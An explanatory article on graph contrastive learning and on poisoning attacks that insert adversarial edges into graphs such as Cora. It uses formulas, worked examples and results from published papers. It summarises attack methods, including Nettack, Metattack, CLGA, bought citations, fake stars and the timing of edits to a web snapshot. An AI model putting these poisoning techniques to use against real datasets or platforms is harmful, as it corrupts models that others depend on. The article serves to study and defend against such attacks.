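# Graph contrastive learning and poisoning by inserted edges

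## Graphs, graph neural networks and attacks on edges

Graph contrastive learning trains a graph neural network without labels by making each node's embedding agree across randomly altered copies of one graph. A graph neural network takes a graph as input and computes an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each node, such as a person in a social network or a paper in a citation network. Later tasks, such as classifying nodes or predicting missing links, use these embeddings. Because the network computes a node's embedding partly from the node's neighbours, someone who adds a few edges before training can spoil the embeddings even of nodes that the new edges don't connect to. This is poisoning by inserted edges, which the literature mostly calls adversarial edges.

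### Graphs and their matrices

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. The usual example in this field is Cora, a citation network in which the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,708 papers, 5,278 edges and 7 classes for Cora, one class for each research topic.

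Two matrices hold the data. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node; $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has a row for every node and a column for every feature. In Cora, each of the 1,433 columns stands for a word, and each row records which of those words a paper uses. The class labels are separate from both matrices, and training may use only a few of them, or none.

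Cora's adjacency matrix is nearly empty. Of the 3,665,278 possible pairs of papers, 3,660,000 have no edge, and an attacker could insert one between any of them. The average paper has fewer than four neighbours, so a single inserted edge makes up a large share of a typical paper's connections.

Two other datasets recur in the experiments. CiteSeer is another citation network, sparser than Cora. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs with no features. The model requires features, so Zhang and colleagues give each blog 32 random numbers. The counts below are theirs, and the last column is calculated from them.

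| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Mean neighbours per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 1,433 | 7 | 3.9 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,552 | 3,703 | 6 | 2.7 |
| PolBlogs | 1,490 | 16,715 | none | 2 | 22.4 |

Papers report different edge counts for Cora and CiteSeer, so "5% of the edges" is not exactly the same number in every paper. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), for example, lists 5,429 edges for Cora and 4,732 for CiteSeer.

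### One layer of a graph convolutional network

The model that Kipf and Welling introduced, the graph convolutional network or GCN, is the usual encoder in graph contrastive learning, that is, the part that turns features and edges into embeddings. They ignore the direction of a citation, which makes $A$ symmetric. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

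Here $H^{(l)}$ holds one row of numbers per node, and the first layer starts from the features, $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with an added edge from every node to itself, so that a node keeps a share of its own features. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$ plus one for the edge to itself. Training sets the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

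For a single node the formula reads

$$h_i' = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}}\; h_j W\right),$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$. The layer takes the node's own numbers and those of its neighbours, scales each down according to the two degrees, adds them up and multiplies by the weights. "Normalised averaging" is a fair description, though the scaling factors of a node need not sum exactly to one. A second layer repeats this on the output of the first, so a network with $k$ layers draws on everything within $k$ steps of a node.

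A graph with four nodes is enough to show what an inserted edge does. One edge joins nodes 1 and 2, and another joins nodes 3 and 4. Nodes 1 and 2 have the single feature 1, and nodes 3 and 4 have the single feature 0. The weights are all 1, and $\sigma$ changes nothing because no number is negative. Before the attack, the layers leave the features unchanged. The attacker then inserts an edge between nodes 2 and 3.

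| Node | Feature | After two layers, no new edge | After one layer, new edge | After two layers, new edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

Nodes 2 and 3 change in the first layer because each now averages in the other. Node 4 changes only in the second layer, when it averages in a neighbour whose value now includes part of node 2's. Node 1 keeps the same edges, but it changes because the degree of node 2 has risen from 2 to 3, which lowers the factor between the two nodes from 1/2 to $1/\sqrt{6}$. After two layers, the new edge has changed all four nodes and shrunk the gap between nodes 2 and 3 from 1 to 0.37. In a larger graph, a two-layer GCN spreads the change to nodes up to two steps from either end of the new edge, which on Cora can mean dozens of papers.

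The same mechanism is the reason for using a GCN. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 79.8% accuracy for a two-layer GCN, against 55.9% for a two-layer network that ignored the edges. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) call the use of the neighbourhood both a core strength of these models and a major vulnerability, because an attacker can change the prediction for a node without changing any of its features or edges.

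### Homophily

Averaging over neighbours helps only if the neighbours are informative. They are informative in most graphs that researchers use because of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a class or have similar features. In a citation graph, for example, papers mostly cite others on their own topic. A paper with an unusual vocabulary may be hard to classify from its words alone, but the average over the papers around it is much more typical of its topic. Averaging removes noise from the individual node and keeps what the neighbourhood has in common. Most graph neural networks assume homophily, as Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Graph Neural Networks for Graphs with Heterophily*, a survey of graphs where nodes with different labels tend to link (heterophily).

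However, Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021) found in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* that ordinary GCNs do well on some heterophilous graphs under certain conditions. For example, if every red node linked only to blue nodes and every blue node only to red ones, each colour would still have its own characteristic average. Averaging needs a regular relation between a node's class and its surroundings. In a citation network that relation is homophily, and an edge between two papers on unrelated topics breaks it for both.

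*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) observes that attack algorithms that can add or delete edges tend to add them rather than delete them, mostly between dissimilar nodes. *EdgePruner* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2023) reports the same tendency in the Contrastive Loss Gradient Attack (CLGA), Zhang and colleagues' attack on graph contrastive learning.

### The vocabulary of attacks

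In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data before the model trains on it. In an evasion attack, the model has already trained on clean data and stays fixed, and the attacker changes only its input. Jin and colleagues put both into one formula. The attacker looks for an altered adjacency matrix $\hat A$ that solves

$$\min_{\hat A}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat A, X)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big).$$

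$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the model does badly, and $\theta^*$ is the trained weights. For evasion, $G'$ is the clean graph, and the weights do not depend on the attack. For poisoning, $G'$ is the altered graph, so every candidate edge changes the weights as well as the input. Poisoning is a much harder problem to solve because the attacker would have to retrain the model to know exactly what an edge does.

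Attacks also differ in their goals. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model misclassify chosen nodes, for instance to pass off a fraudulent account as honest. An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's performance over the whole graph. Nettack, introduced in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), is the standard targeted attack, and Metattack (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) is the standard untargeted one.

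*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, a large benchmark by Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), shows how much a single change can affect a chosen node. With one change allowed per target on Cora, poisoning with Nettack made a GCN misclassify about 33% of the targets it had previously classified correctly. With a crude rule that picks edges by degree and features, without using any model, the figure was about 15%. These rates depend heavily on which nodes are targeted. Well-connected nodes are harder to attack, and the usual selection of targets under-represents them, so the benchmark includes the best-connected nodes among its fifty targets.

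The attack budget limits the number of edges that the attacker may change:

$$\sum_{u<v} \left|A_{uv} - \hat A_{uv}\right| \le \Delta.$$

Adding or deleting an edge counts as one change, and moving an edge counts as two. The budget for an untargeted attack is usually a percentage of the graph's edges. Zhang and colleagues use 1%, 5% and 10%, which on Cora comes to 52, 263 and 527 changes.

Such percentages can allow many changes. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that 5% on Cora-ML, a related citation network, allows 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 neighbours. With no limit per node, the attacker can replace the whole neighbourhood of many nodes. Some attacks therefore carry extra restrictions. Nettack must keep the distribution of degrees statistically close to the original, and Metattack must also leave no node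 without edges. Both rules are meant to keep the changes unnoticeable to a human observer, which is much harder to define for a graph than for a photograph.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In the common gray-box setting, they see the graph, the features and some of the labels, but not the model. They build a surrogate model to stand in for it, choose edges that damage the surrogate, and expect the damage to carry over to the real model. Metattack's surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear step between its layers, which simplifies computation. The assumption that attackers can see this data is reasonable for citation networks, since links, texts and topics are public, as Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) remark in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*. If the nodes have no labels, the attacker needs a label-free attack, which chooses edges without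 knowing any node's class.

### Why poisoning is the natural threat

In image classification, training and test pictures are separate, so an attacker can wait until the model is trained and then alter a new picture. Cora is a single graph, and the model trains on every paper, word list and citation in it, including those of the papers it will later classify, but without those papers' labels. This is called the transductive setting. Zügner and colleagues concluded in 2018 that changing a test node's edges therefore changes the training data, so an attack that assumes a fixed model is unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues give the same reason for studying poisoning in contrastive learning, where the encoder also trains on all the nodes.

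Gosch, Geisler and their co-authors make the point from the defender's side. Suppose that a model has trained on the clean graph and an attacker alters the graph afterwards. The defender can restore the clean graph before making predictions, so no attack on the edges affects accuracy. This defence is a trick, but it proves that evasion is not a threat when only the attack can change the graph. The defender cannot do the same against poisoning, having never had a clean copy.

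Evasion matters again in the inductive setting, where new nodes arrive after training. An encoder trained by contrastive learning can embed these nodes too. Whether evasion or poisoning is the relevant threat depends on how people use the model.

The defender's one other option is to ignore the edges altogether. A model that uses only the features is immune to any change in $A$, but it loses the benefit of averaging. A graph model that performs worse than this feature-only baseline would do better without its graph. Zügner and Günnemann showed that Metattack can push GCNs below that level.

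### How an attacker might come to add edges

On a social network, adding an edge can be as easy as following someone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker create fake users and have them follow real ones, and Jin and colleagues imagine fraudsters who fake connections to customers with good credit. Merchants sell such links in the form of fake stars on GitHub, a software platform where users star projects they like. They usually sell the stars in batches of 50 or 100. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) treated each star as an edge between an account and a project, and identified 6.0 million suspected fakes across 18,617 projects between July 2019 and December 2024.

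Citations can also be bought. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, invented a scientist, generated 20 papers under that name with a language model, and bought 50 citations to them. Fifty links is almost the entire 1% budget on Cora, but the comparison overstates what a buyer can do. The purchased citations all led to one author, in an index vastly larger than Cora, whereas the attacks in the literature pick the most damaging pairs anywhere in the graph. Fake accounts and fake papers also add new nodes, but the attacks assume edges between existing nodes. Inserting such an edge requires control of at least one of the two nodes, for example through a hijacked account.

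A poisoned dataset gives the attacker that freedom. In the scenario of Kato and colleagues, the attacker publishes a graph on which someone else trains an encoder, and can set any entry of $A$ before releasing it. An attacker can also tamper with someone else's dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how to edit a source such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the false content enters the copy even if editors soon remove it from the site. The paper does not cover graphs, but a graph of links between Wikipedia articles, built from such a snapshot, would be vulnerable to the same method.

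## How contrastive training produces node embeddings

Graph contrastive learning usually compares two randomly altered copies of the graph, called views. Training must make each node's two embeddings agree and keep the embeddings of different nodes apart. *Deep Graph Contrastive Representation Learning* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced GRACE, the standard method of this kind. *CORE* (2025), a paper on reconstructing masked features, still uses GRACE as the typical example of contrastive learning on nodes.

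### One training step of GRACE

GRACE begins each training step by making two new views of the graph. For both, it deletes each edge with a probability fixed for that view and sets randomly chosen columns of the feature matrix to zero. The mask is the same for all nodes, so on Cora, masking a word removes it from the features of all 2,708 papers. Zhu and colleagues delete 20% of Cora's edges and mask 30% of its features in the first view, and 40% of each in the second. An edge therefore has a 48% chance of being in both views, a 44% chance of being in only one, and an 8% chance of being in neither. On CiteSeer, the second view keeps all the edges.

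Masking features sometimes matters more than deleting edges. On CiteSeer, accuracy was 72.1% with both, 72.0% without edge deletion and 69.9% without masking. On DBLP, another citation network, the two contributed about equally. Very high rates do harm. For example, if GRACE deletes 90% of the edges, most nodes lose all their neighbours, so the encoder has little left to average.

A two-layer GCN then encodes both views with the same weights. It produces embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_N$ from the first view and $v_1, \dots, v_N$ from the second. Both $u_i$ and $v_i$ represent node $i$, and they differ only because of the random alterations. On Cora, each embedding has 128 numbers.

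Before comparing embeddings, GRACE passes them through a projection head $g$, a small two-layer network trained together with the encoder. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between their projections, $s(u,v) = \cos(g(u), g(v))$. It is 1 if the projections point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The head makes the comparison more flexible during training, and later tasks do not use it.

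The contrastive loss for node $i$ in the first view is

$$\ell(u_i,v_i) = -\log \frac{e^{s(u_i,v_i)/\tau}}{e^{s(u_i,v_i)/\tau} + \sum_{k\neq i} e^{s(u_i,v_k)/\tau} + \sum_{k\neq i} e^{s(u_i,u_k)/\tau}}.$$

The numerator contains the positive pair, which is node $i$ in one view and the same node in the other. The denominator contains the positive pair plus all the negative pairs, which match node $i$ with every other node in the second view (the first sum) and in the first view (the second sum). The loss is low when the positive pair makes up most of the denominator. Each embedding has $2(N-1)$ negatives, or 5,414 on Cora. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that determines how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

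The formula treats the two views differently, because its last sum covers only the view of $u_i$. GRACE therefore computes it in both directions and averages over all nodes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\ell(u_i,v_i)+\ell(v_i,u_i)\big].$$

Zhu and colleagues write the same expression without the minus sign and maximise it. At the end of each step, GRACE computes how the loss changes with each weight in the encoder and the head, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training on Cora takes 200 steps.

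### A worked example with three nodes

In a graph with three nodes, the embedding $u_1$ has one positive partner, $v_1$, and four negatives: $v_2$, $v_3$, $u_2$ and $u_3$. Let the temperature be 0.4, which is the default in *train_GCA.py*, a public script that trains a close variant of GRACE. If the positive similarity is 0.9 and all four negative similarities are 0.2, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{0.9/0.4}}{e^{0.9/0.4}+4\,e^{0.2/0.4}} = -\log\frac{9.49}{9.49+6.59} \approx 0.53.$$

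If the alterations change node 1 more, so that the positive similarity is only 0.5, the numerator falls to 3.49 and the loss doubles to about 1.06. The table shows two more cases.

| Positive similarity | Negative similarities | Positive pair's share of the denominator | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | four at 0.2 | 59% | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | four at 0.2 | 35% | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | three at 0.2, one at 0.8 | 43% | 0.83 |
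| 1 | four at 1 | 20% | 1.61 |

In the third row, one of the negatives closely resembles node 1. Because the loss uses exponentials, training pushes this negative away $e^{(0.8-0.2)/0.4} \approx 4.5$ times as strongly as each of the others. At a temperature of 0.1, the factor would be about 400. The push is the same whether or not the two nodes belong to the same class, since the loss does not use labels. Cora has seven topics, so on average at least about one negative in seven is a paper on the same topic.

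The last row describes an encoder that gives every node the same embedding. The two views agree perfectly, but the embeddings are useless. This failure is called collapse, and GRACE avoids it because the negatives make the loss high when all embeddings are the same. Zhu and colleagues tried leaving out the negatives from the node's own view, which gives the widely used InfoNCE loss. Accuracy fell on all four citation networks, for example from 86.7% to 85.0% on PubMed.

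Agreement between views produces useful embeddings because random alteration removes individual citations and words. To keep $u_i$ and $v_i$ close, the encoder has to rely on what many of a paper's words and citations have in common, which in a homophilous graph is mostly the paper's topic.

Zhu and colleagues also justify their objective formally by proving that it is a lower bound on the mutual information between the input and the two embeddings, which measures how much the embeddings reveal about the input. As stated, the bound is trivially true, because the objective is the logarithm of a fraction and therefore negative, while mutual information is never negative. Adding $\log N$ gives a more informative bound without affecting training. However, a tighter bound need not mean better embeddings, since InfoNCE gives a tighter bound than their objective but did worse in their experiments.

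### The frozen encoder

After training, researchers discard the projection head, freeze the encoder, and run it once on the input graph with all edges and features in place. In *train_GCA.py*, each training step deletes edges at random, but the final embeddings come from the complete edge list, including any edges an attacker inserted. The script can optionally load a poisoned graph, which it then uses for both training and the final embeddings. An inserted edge therefore affects both the encoder's weights and the averages that the frozen encoder computes.

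To test the embeddings, researchers train a logistic regression classifier on the embeddings of labelled nodes. For each class, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, then converts the sums into probabilities. *Large-Scale Representation Learning on Graphs via Bootstrapping* (Thakoor, Tallec and colleagues, 2021) specifies that no gradients flow back into the encoder, so the labels cannot improve the embeddings. The classifier is deliberately simple and can separate classes only by flat boundaries, so high accuracy means that the encoder has already mostly separated the classes.

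GRACE adopted this evaluation from an earlier method, *Deep Graph Infomax* (Veličković, Fedus and colleagues, 2018). With labels for a tenth of Cora's papers, GRACE reached 83.3%, slightly above the 82.8% of a GCN trained on the labels directly. Logistic regression on the raw word lists reached only 64.8%.

Much of this gain comes from averaging over neighbours, which requires no training. Veličković and colleagues also tested their encoder with random, untrained weights. Using 140 labelled papers from Cora, they obtained the following accuracies:

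| Input to the logistic regression | Accuracy on Cora |
|---|---|
| Raw features | 47.9% |
| Embeddings from the untrained encoder | 69.3% |
| Embeddings from the trained encoder | 82.3% |

Averaging with random weights adds 21 points, and training adds another 13. Training can add much less. On Amazon-Photo, a network of products that customers often buy together, Thakoor and colleagues measured 78.5% accuracy with raw features, 92.1% with an untrained GCN and 92.8% with GRACE. The quality of the embeddings therefore depends heavily on the averaging, which inserted edges corrupt.

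### What other methods compare

Other methods keep the frozen encoder and the logistic regression but change the training. They differ in what they compare, whether they use negatives, and whether they delete edges.

| Method | What should agree | Negatives | Edge deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | A node's embeddings in two views | All other nodes in both views | Same rate for all edges |
| GCA | A node's embeddings in two views | All other nodes in both views | Less often around central nodes |
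| DGI | A node and a summary of the graph | Nodes of a corrupted graph | None |
| BGRL | A prediction from one view and an embedding from the other | None | Same rate for all edges |
| GCN-MLP | A graph-based and a feature-only embedding | None | None |

**GCA.** Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Contrastive Learning with Adaptive Augmentation*, kept the loss of GRACE and changed the alterations. They argue that deleting influential edges makes the embeddings worse, so GCA keeps the edges of central nodes more often. The centrality of a node can simply be its number of neighbours, and the centrality of an edge is the average over its two ends. If $c_{ij}$ is the logarithm of that average, GCA deletes the edge with probability

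$$p_{ij} = \min\left(\frac{c_{\max}-c_{ij}}{c_{\max}-\bar c}\;p_e,\; p_{\max}\right),$$

where $c_{\max}$ and $\bar c$ are the highest and the mean value of $c_{ij}$ in the graph. The overall rate $p_e$ is a setting, and so is the cap $p_{\max}$, which is 0.7 in their experiments. The most central edge always stays, and an edge with the mean value goes with probability $p_e$.

Suppose the highest edge centrality is 100, $\bar c$ corresponds to a centrality of 10, and $p_e$ is 0.3. GCA then drops an edge with centrality 2 with probability 0.51. It treats features similarly and is more likely to keep words that occur in influential papers.

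GCA improves only modestly on GRACE. When Zhu and colleagues made both kinds of alteration uniform again, which turns GCA back into GRACE, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 86.3% on Amazon-Computers and by less than half a percentage point on the other four datasets. GCA also cannot distinguish genuine edges from inserted ones, so it gives an inserted edge at a well-connected node the same protection as a genuine one.

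**Deep Graph Infomax (DGI)**, by Veličković and colleagues, compares nodes with the whole graph. It encodes the unaltered graph, averages all the node embeddings $h_i$, and maps each entry of the average into the range from 0 to 1 to get a summary vector $r$. DGI then makes a corrupted graph by keeping the edges and shuffling the features among the nodes. On Cora, this moves each paper's word list to another paper's place in the citation network. The same encoder turns the corrupted graph into embeddings $\tilde h_j$.

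A scoring function $D(h,r) = \sigma(h^\top W r)$, in which $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, estimates how likely an embedding is to come from the real graph. Training adjusts the encoder and the matrix $W$ to maximise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log D(h_i,r) + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\big(1-D(\tilde h_j,r)\big)\right).$$

The two graphs contain the same word lists and the same edges, but differ in which word list is assigned to which paper. Telling them apart requires embeddings that capture how a paper's words relate to those of the papers around it. Veličković and colleagues tried other ways of corrupting the graph and got the best embeddings from those that preserve the edges. Every inserted edge is therefore present at every training step.

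**BGRL.** GRACE compares each node with all the others, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Thakoor and colleagues found that GRACE used 5.14 GB on Amazon-Computers, which has 13,752 nodes, and ran out of memory on a 16 GB graphics card when run on a network of 34,493 physicists. They also tried comparing each node with only a random sample of the others. On a network of 169,343 papers, accuracy was 60.2% with two sampled nodes per node and 71.5% with 2,048.

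Their own method, Bootstrapped Graph Latents or BGRL, needs no negatives. It reached 71.6% on the same network and used only 0.58 GB on Amazon-Computers. BGRL deletes edges and masks features as GRACE does, but it uses two encoders. The online encoder, with weights $\theta$, computes embeddings $u_i$ from the first view. The target encoder, with weights $\phi$, computes embeddings $v_i$ from the second. A small network $q$ then tries to predict $v_i$ from $u_i$, with the loss

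$$-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(q(u_i),\,v_i\big).$$

The gradient of this loss updates only the online encoder and the predictor. The target encoder's weights $\phi$ slowly track the online encoder's weights $\theta$ through a moving average, $\phi \leftarrow m\phi + (1-m)\theta$, with $m$ between 0 and 1. BGRL also swaps the two views and adds the resulting loss.

Giving every node the same embedding would minimise this loss, and BGRL has no negatives to prevent it. However, BGRL does not directly minimise the loss over both sets of weights, and Thakoor and colleagues observed no such collapse in their experiments. They call only methods with negatives "contrastive", but Zhang and colleagues count BGRL as graph contrastive learning because it also makes the two embeddings of a node agree.

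**GCN-MLP.** Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, dispensed with both negatives and random alterations. Their method, GCN-MLP, gets its two views from two different encoders. A GCN computes $z_i^{s}$ from the features and the edges. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network that processes each node's features separately, computes $z_i^{f}$. Training makes the two agree by minimising

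$$1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(z_i^{s},\,z_i^{f}\big).$$

The final embedding is the weighted sum $z_i = \beta z_i^{s} + (1-\beta)z_i^{f}$, where $\beta$ is either 0.5 or the value that gives the best accuracy on labelled validation nodes.

The method combines these two encoders because they make different errors. Averaging over neighbours removes much of the noise in a paper's own words but adds an error that depends on which neighbours the paper has. If the two errors are unrelated, they partly cancel in the sum. For example, averaging two unrelated errors of equal size typically gives an error about 71% as large, while averaging two identical errors gives no reduction. The loss keeps the informative parts of the two embeddings aligned so that they do not cancel too. Zhao and colleagues support the design with several proofs, but they describe as heuristic their argument that the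 two errors become less correlated.

GCN-MLP is designed mainly for heterophilous graphs. On the heterophilous graph Wisconsin, it reached 85.3%, against 79.4% for the best competing method. On Cora it is weak even without an attack, with 77.3% against 80.0% for GRACE and 84.2% for the best method in the comparison. It needs both kinds of encoder. On Cora, two MLPs reached 64.4% and two GCNs 56.2%. Two encoders of the same kind with the same input can agree just by having the same weights, which may be why these pairs learn so little.

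The MLP does not use the edges, so an edge inserted after training can change only the GCN's part of the embedding. An attacker who poisons the graph before training can also influence the MLP's weights, because the MLP learns to agree with a GCN that averages over the inserted edges.

### Why random edge deletion seemed to promise robustness

The loss gives a reason to expect contrastive training to resist attacks on edges. Suppose one of a node's edges is in the first view but missing from the second. If the node's embedding depends strongly on this edge, $u_i$ and $v_i$ differ and the loss is high, as when the similarity in the worked example drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Training therefore favours weights that make the embedding depend little on any single edge. Zhu and colleagues write in the GCA paper that the embeddings tend to become invariant to the alterations. If removing an edge barely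 changes an embedding, adding a few edges should also barely change it.

Zhang and colleagues accept this reasoning. They expect embeddings from contrastive training to withstand small changes to the graph better than those from conventional methods, and they treat the random alterations as an obstacle to their attack. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods*, Guerranti, Yi and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work on images and text in which contrastive training made models more robust to adversarial examples, wrong labels and shifts in the data, though their own tests on graphs cast doubt on whether graph models benefit in the same way.

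The argument applies only to methods that delete edges, which excludes DGI and GCN-MLP. It has weaknesses even for GRACE. The loss is an average over random deletions, so it can be low even when a few particular edges matter a great deal, and an attacker looks for those edges. The views also never add edges, so training on a clean graph doesn't expose the encoder to new links between unrelated papers. If the graph is already poisoned, such links appear in the views, but they are also in the full graph that the frozen encoder uses to compute the final embeddings.

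A GCN also learns no weights for individual edges. The degrees of the two connected nodes determine how much a neighbour counts in the average, and training changes only how the encoder uses the features. The encoder can learn to rely on words that vary little between neighbours, but not to ignore a particular edge.

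## How an inserted edge damages the views and the embeddings

When Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on GCA, they set the deletion rates to 30% in the first view and 40% in the second. If each rate applies equally to every edge, an inserted edge survives in both views 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6), in exactly one view 46% of the time, and in neither 12% of the time.

Over GRACE's 200 training steps on Cora, an inserted edge will be in both views about 84 times, in one view about 92 times and in neither about 24 times. After training, the encoder runs on the whole graph, and then the edge is always there. This is also how Zhu, Ai and colleagues (2023), in *Homophily-Driven Sanitation View for Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, compute the embeddings in their tests of several contrastive methods. (They are not the group that developed GRACE and GCA.)

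Random deletion removes genuine and inserted edges at the same rate, so on average it doesn't make the graph cleaner. If 250 of 5,500 edges are inserted, the first view has on average 175 inserted edges among 3,850, which is still 4.5%. Papers with few citations can be affected more than this average suggests. If a paper has one genuine edge and one inserted edge, only the inserted edge survives in 24% of the second views, and the paper's only remaining neighbour is then false.

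### When both views contain the edge

The contrastive loss compares a node's two embeddings with each other. It has no term for the embedding the node would have had on the clean graph, so two embeddings that are wrong in the same way still count as agreeing.

A simplified layer shows the size of the error. Suppose that a node and its $d$ neighbours all have the same feature vector, and that the layer takes a plain average over the node and its neighbours. The attacker adds one neighbour with an orthogonal feature vector, such as a paper with no words in common with the others. The cosine similarity between the node's new average and its old one is then

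$$\frac{d+1}{\sqrt{(d+1)^2+1}}.$$

The last column of the table gives the similarity between the averages at the two ends of the inserted edge when the node at the other end also has $d$ neighbours identical to itself. This similarity was 0 before the attack.

| Neighbours before the attack ($d$) | Similarity to the node's old average | Similarity between the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.707 | 1.00 |
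| 1 | 0.894 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.995 | 0.20 |

An inserted edge hardly moves the vector of a node with nine neighbours. If the node has one neighbour, its vector still points mostly in its old direction, but becomes very similar to that of a node it has nothing in common with. If the edge joins two nodes with no other neighbours, their vectors become identical, because both become the average of the two.

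If both views contain the inserted edge and are otherwise unaltered, the node's two embeddings are the same, so the positive similarity is 1, as on the clean graph, even though both embeddings are wrong.

The two ends of the inserted edge form a negative pair, so when their similarity rises from 0 to 0.8, the denominator of the loss grows and training pushes them apart. Training also pushes genuine neighbours apart, because they form negative pairs too and the loss does not depend on whether an edge is genuine. In the example with $d = 1$, the node's similarity to its genuine neighbour is 0.894, so training pushes this pair apart harder than the two ends of the inserted edge.

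### When only one view contains the edge

If the edge is in one view and missing from the other, the node's two embeddings differ. With $d = 1$ and no other changes, the positive similarity is 0.894 instead of 1. With a temperature of 0.4 and four negatives at similarity 0.2, as in the earlier example with three nodes, the loss rises from 0.43 to 0.53.

Zhang and colleagues consider two views that are identical except for one edge. The loss would fall if the edge were removed from the view that has it or added to the view that lacks it. The two gradients therefore point in opposite directions, and they largely cancel when the attack adds them. Agreement between the views also does not favour the true graph, because copying a false edge into the second view makes the views agree just as well as removing it from the first.

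Training can do neither, since it changes only the weights, but it can reduce the disagreement by giving less weight to the features in which the two ends differ. If the weights halve the feature that only the inserted neighbour has, the similarity in the example rises from 0.894 to 0.970. On a clean graph, this effect is useful because it reduces the influence of words that vary among papers on one topic. An edge between two topics makes training reduce the influence of the words that distinguish those topics. The negative pairs counteract this, because embeddings that depend on too few words become hard to distinguish.

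### How much of the damage comes from training

An inserted edge affects both the encoder's weights and the final averages. Comparing poisoning with evasion, in which the edges are inserted only after training, helps separate the two effects.

*Similarity Preserving Adversarial Graph Contrastive Learning* (In, Yoon and Park, 2023) reports both settings for Cora. Without an attack, GRACE reached 82.1% and GCA 81.5%.

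| Changed edges | GRACE, poisoning | GRACE, evasion | GCA, poisoning | GCA, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.4% | 78.9% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| 10% | 75.5% | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| 15% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 68.4% | 68.0% |
| 20% | 55.2% | 56.5% | 53.4% | 54.7% |
| 25% | 51.3% | 51.5% | 49.5% | 49.8% |

The two settings differ by at most 1.5 points, while the attack lowers scores by up to 32. Almost all the damage therefore occurs even when the encoder has never trained on a false edge. At a budget of 20%, both methods do worse than a version of GRACE that ignores the edges, which scores 63.2% at every budget.

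This does not prove that training on corrupted views is harmless. An encoder that trains on a poisoned graph may adapt to it in some ways and deteriorate in others, and the table shows only the net result. A classifier that learns from poisoned embeddings can also adjust to them. An attacker might also find edges that are better at misleading the training. Still, the result fits earlier experiments on clean graphs, where averaging over neighbours contributed more to accuracy than training did, so corrupting the averages destroys the larger contribution.

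GRACE can also be compared with DGI, which never deletes edges. Zhu, Ai and colleagues measured 81.0% for both methods on clean Cora. Both fell to 79.0% after CLGA, the label-free attack by Zhang and colleagues, changed 5% of the edges. When it changed 20%, GRACE scored 73.1% and DGI 71.9%. Under Metattack, which uses labels, GRACE scored 41.2% and DGI 51.4% at 20%. The two methods differ in more than edge deletion, but there is no sign in these figures that deleting edges at random protects the embeddings much.

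Accuracy can also understate the damage. Zhu, Ai and colleagues grouped GCA's embeddings into clusters without labels and measured how well the clusters matched the topics. On Cora, this score fell by 22% when CLGA changed 5% of the edges and by 41% at 20%, while GCA's classification accuracy fell by only 4% and 13% of its original value. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a larger fall in the clustering score makes sense. Logistic regression can learn from labelled nodes which parts of a damaged embedding still separate the topics, whereas clustering depends on the distances between the embeddings as they are.

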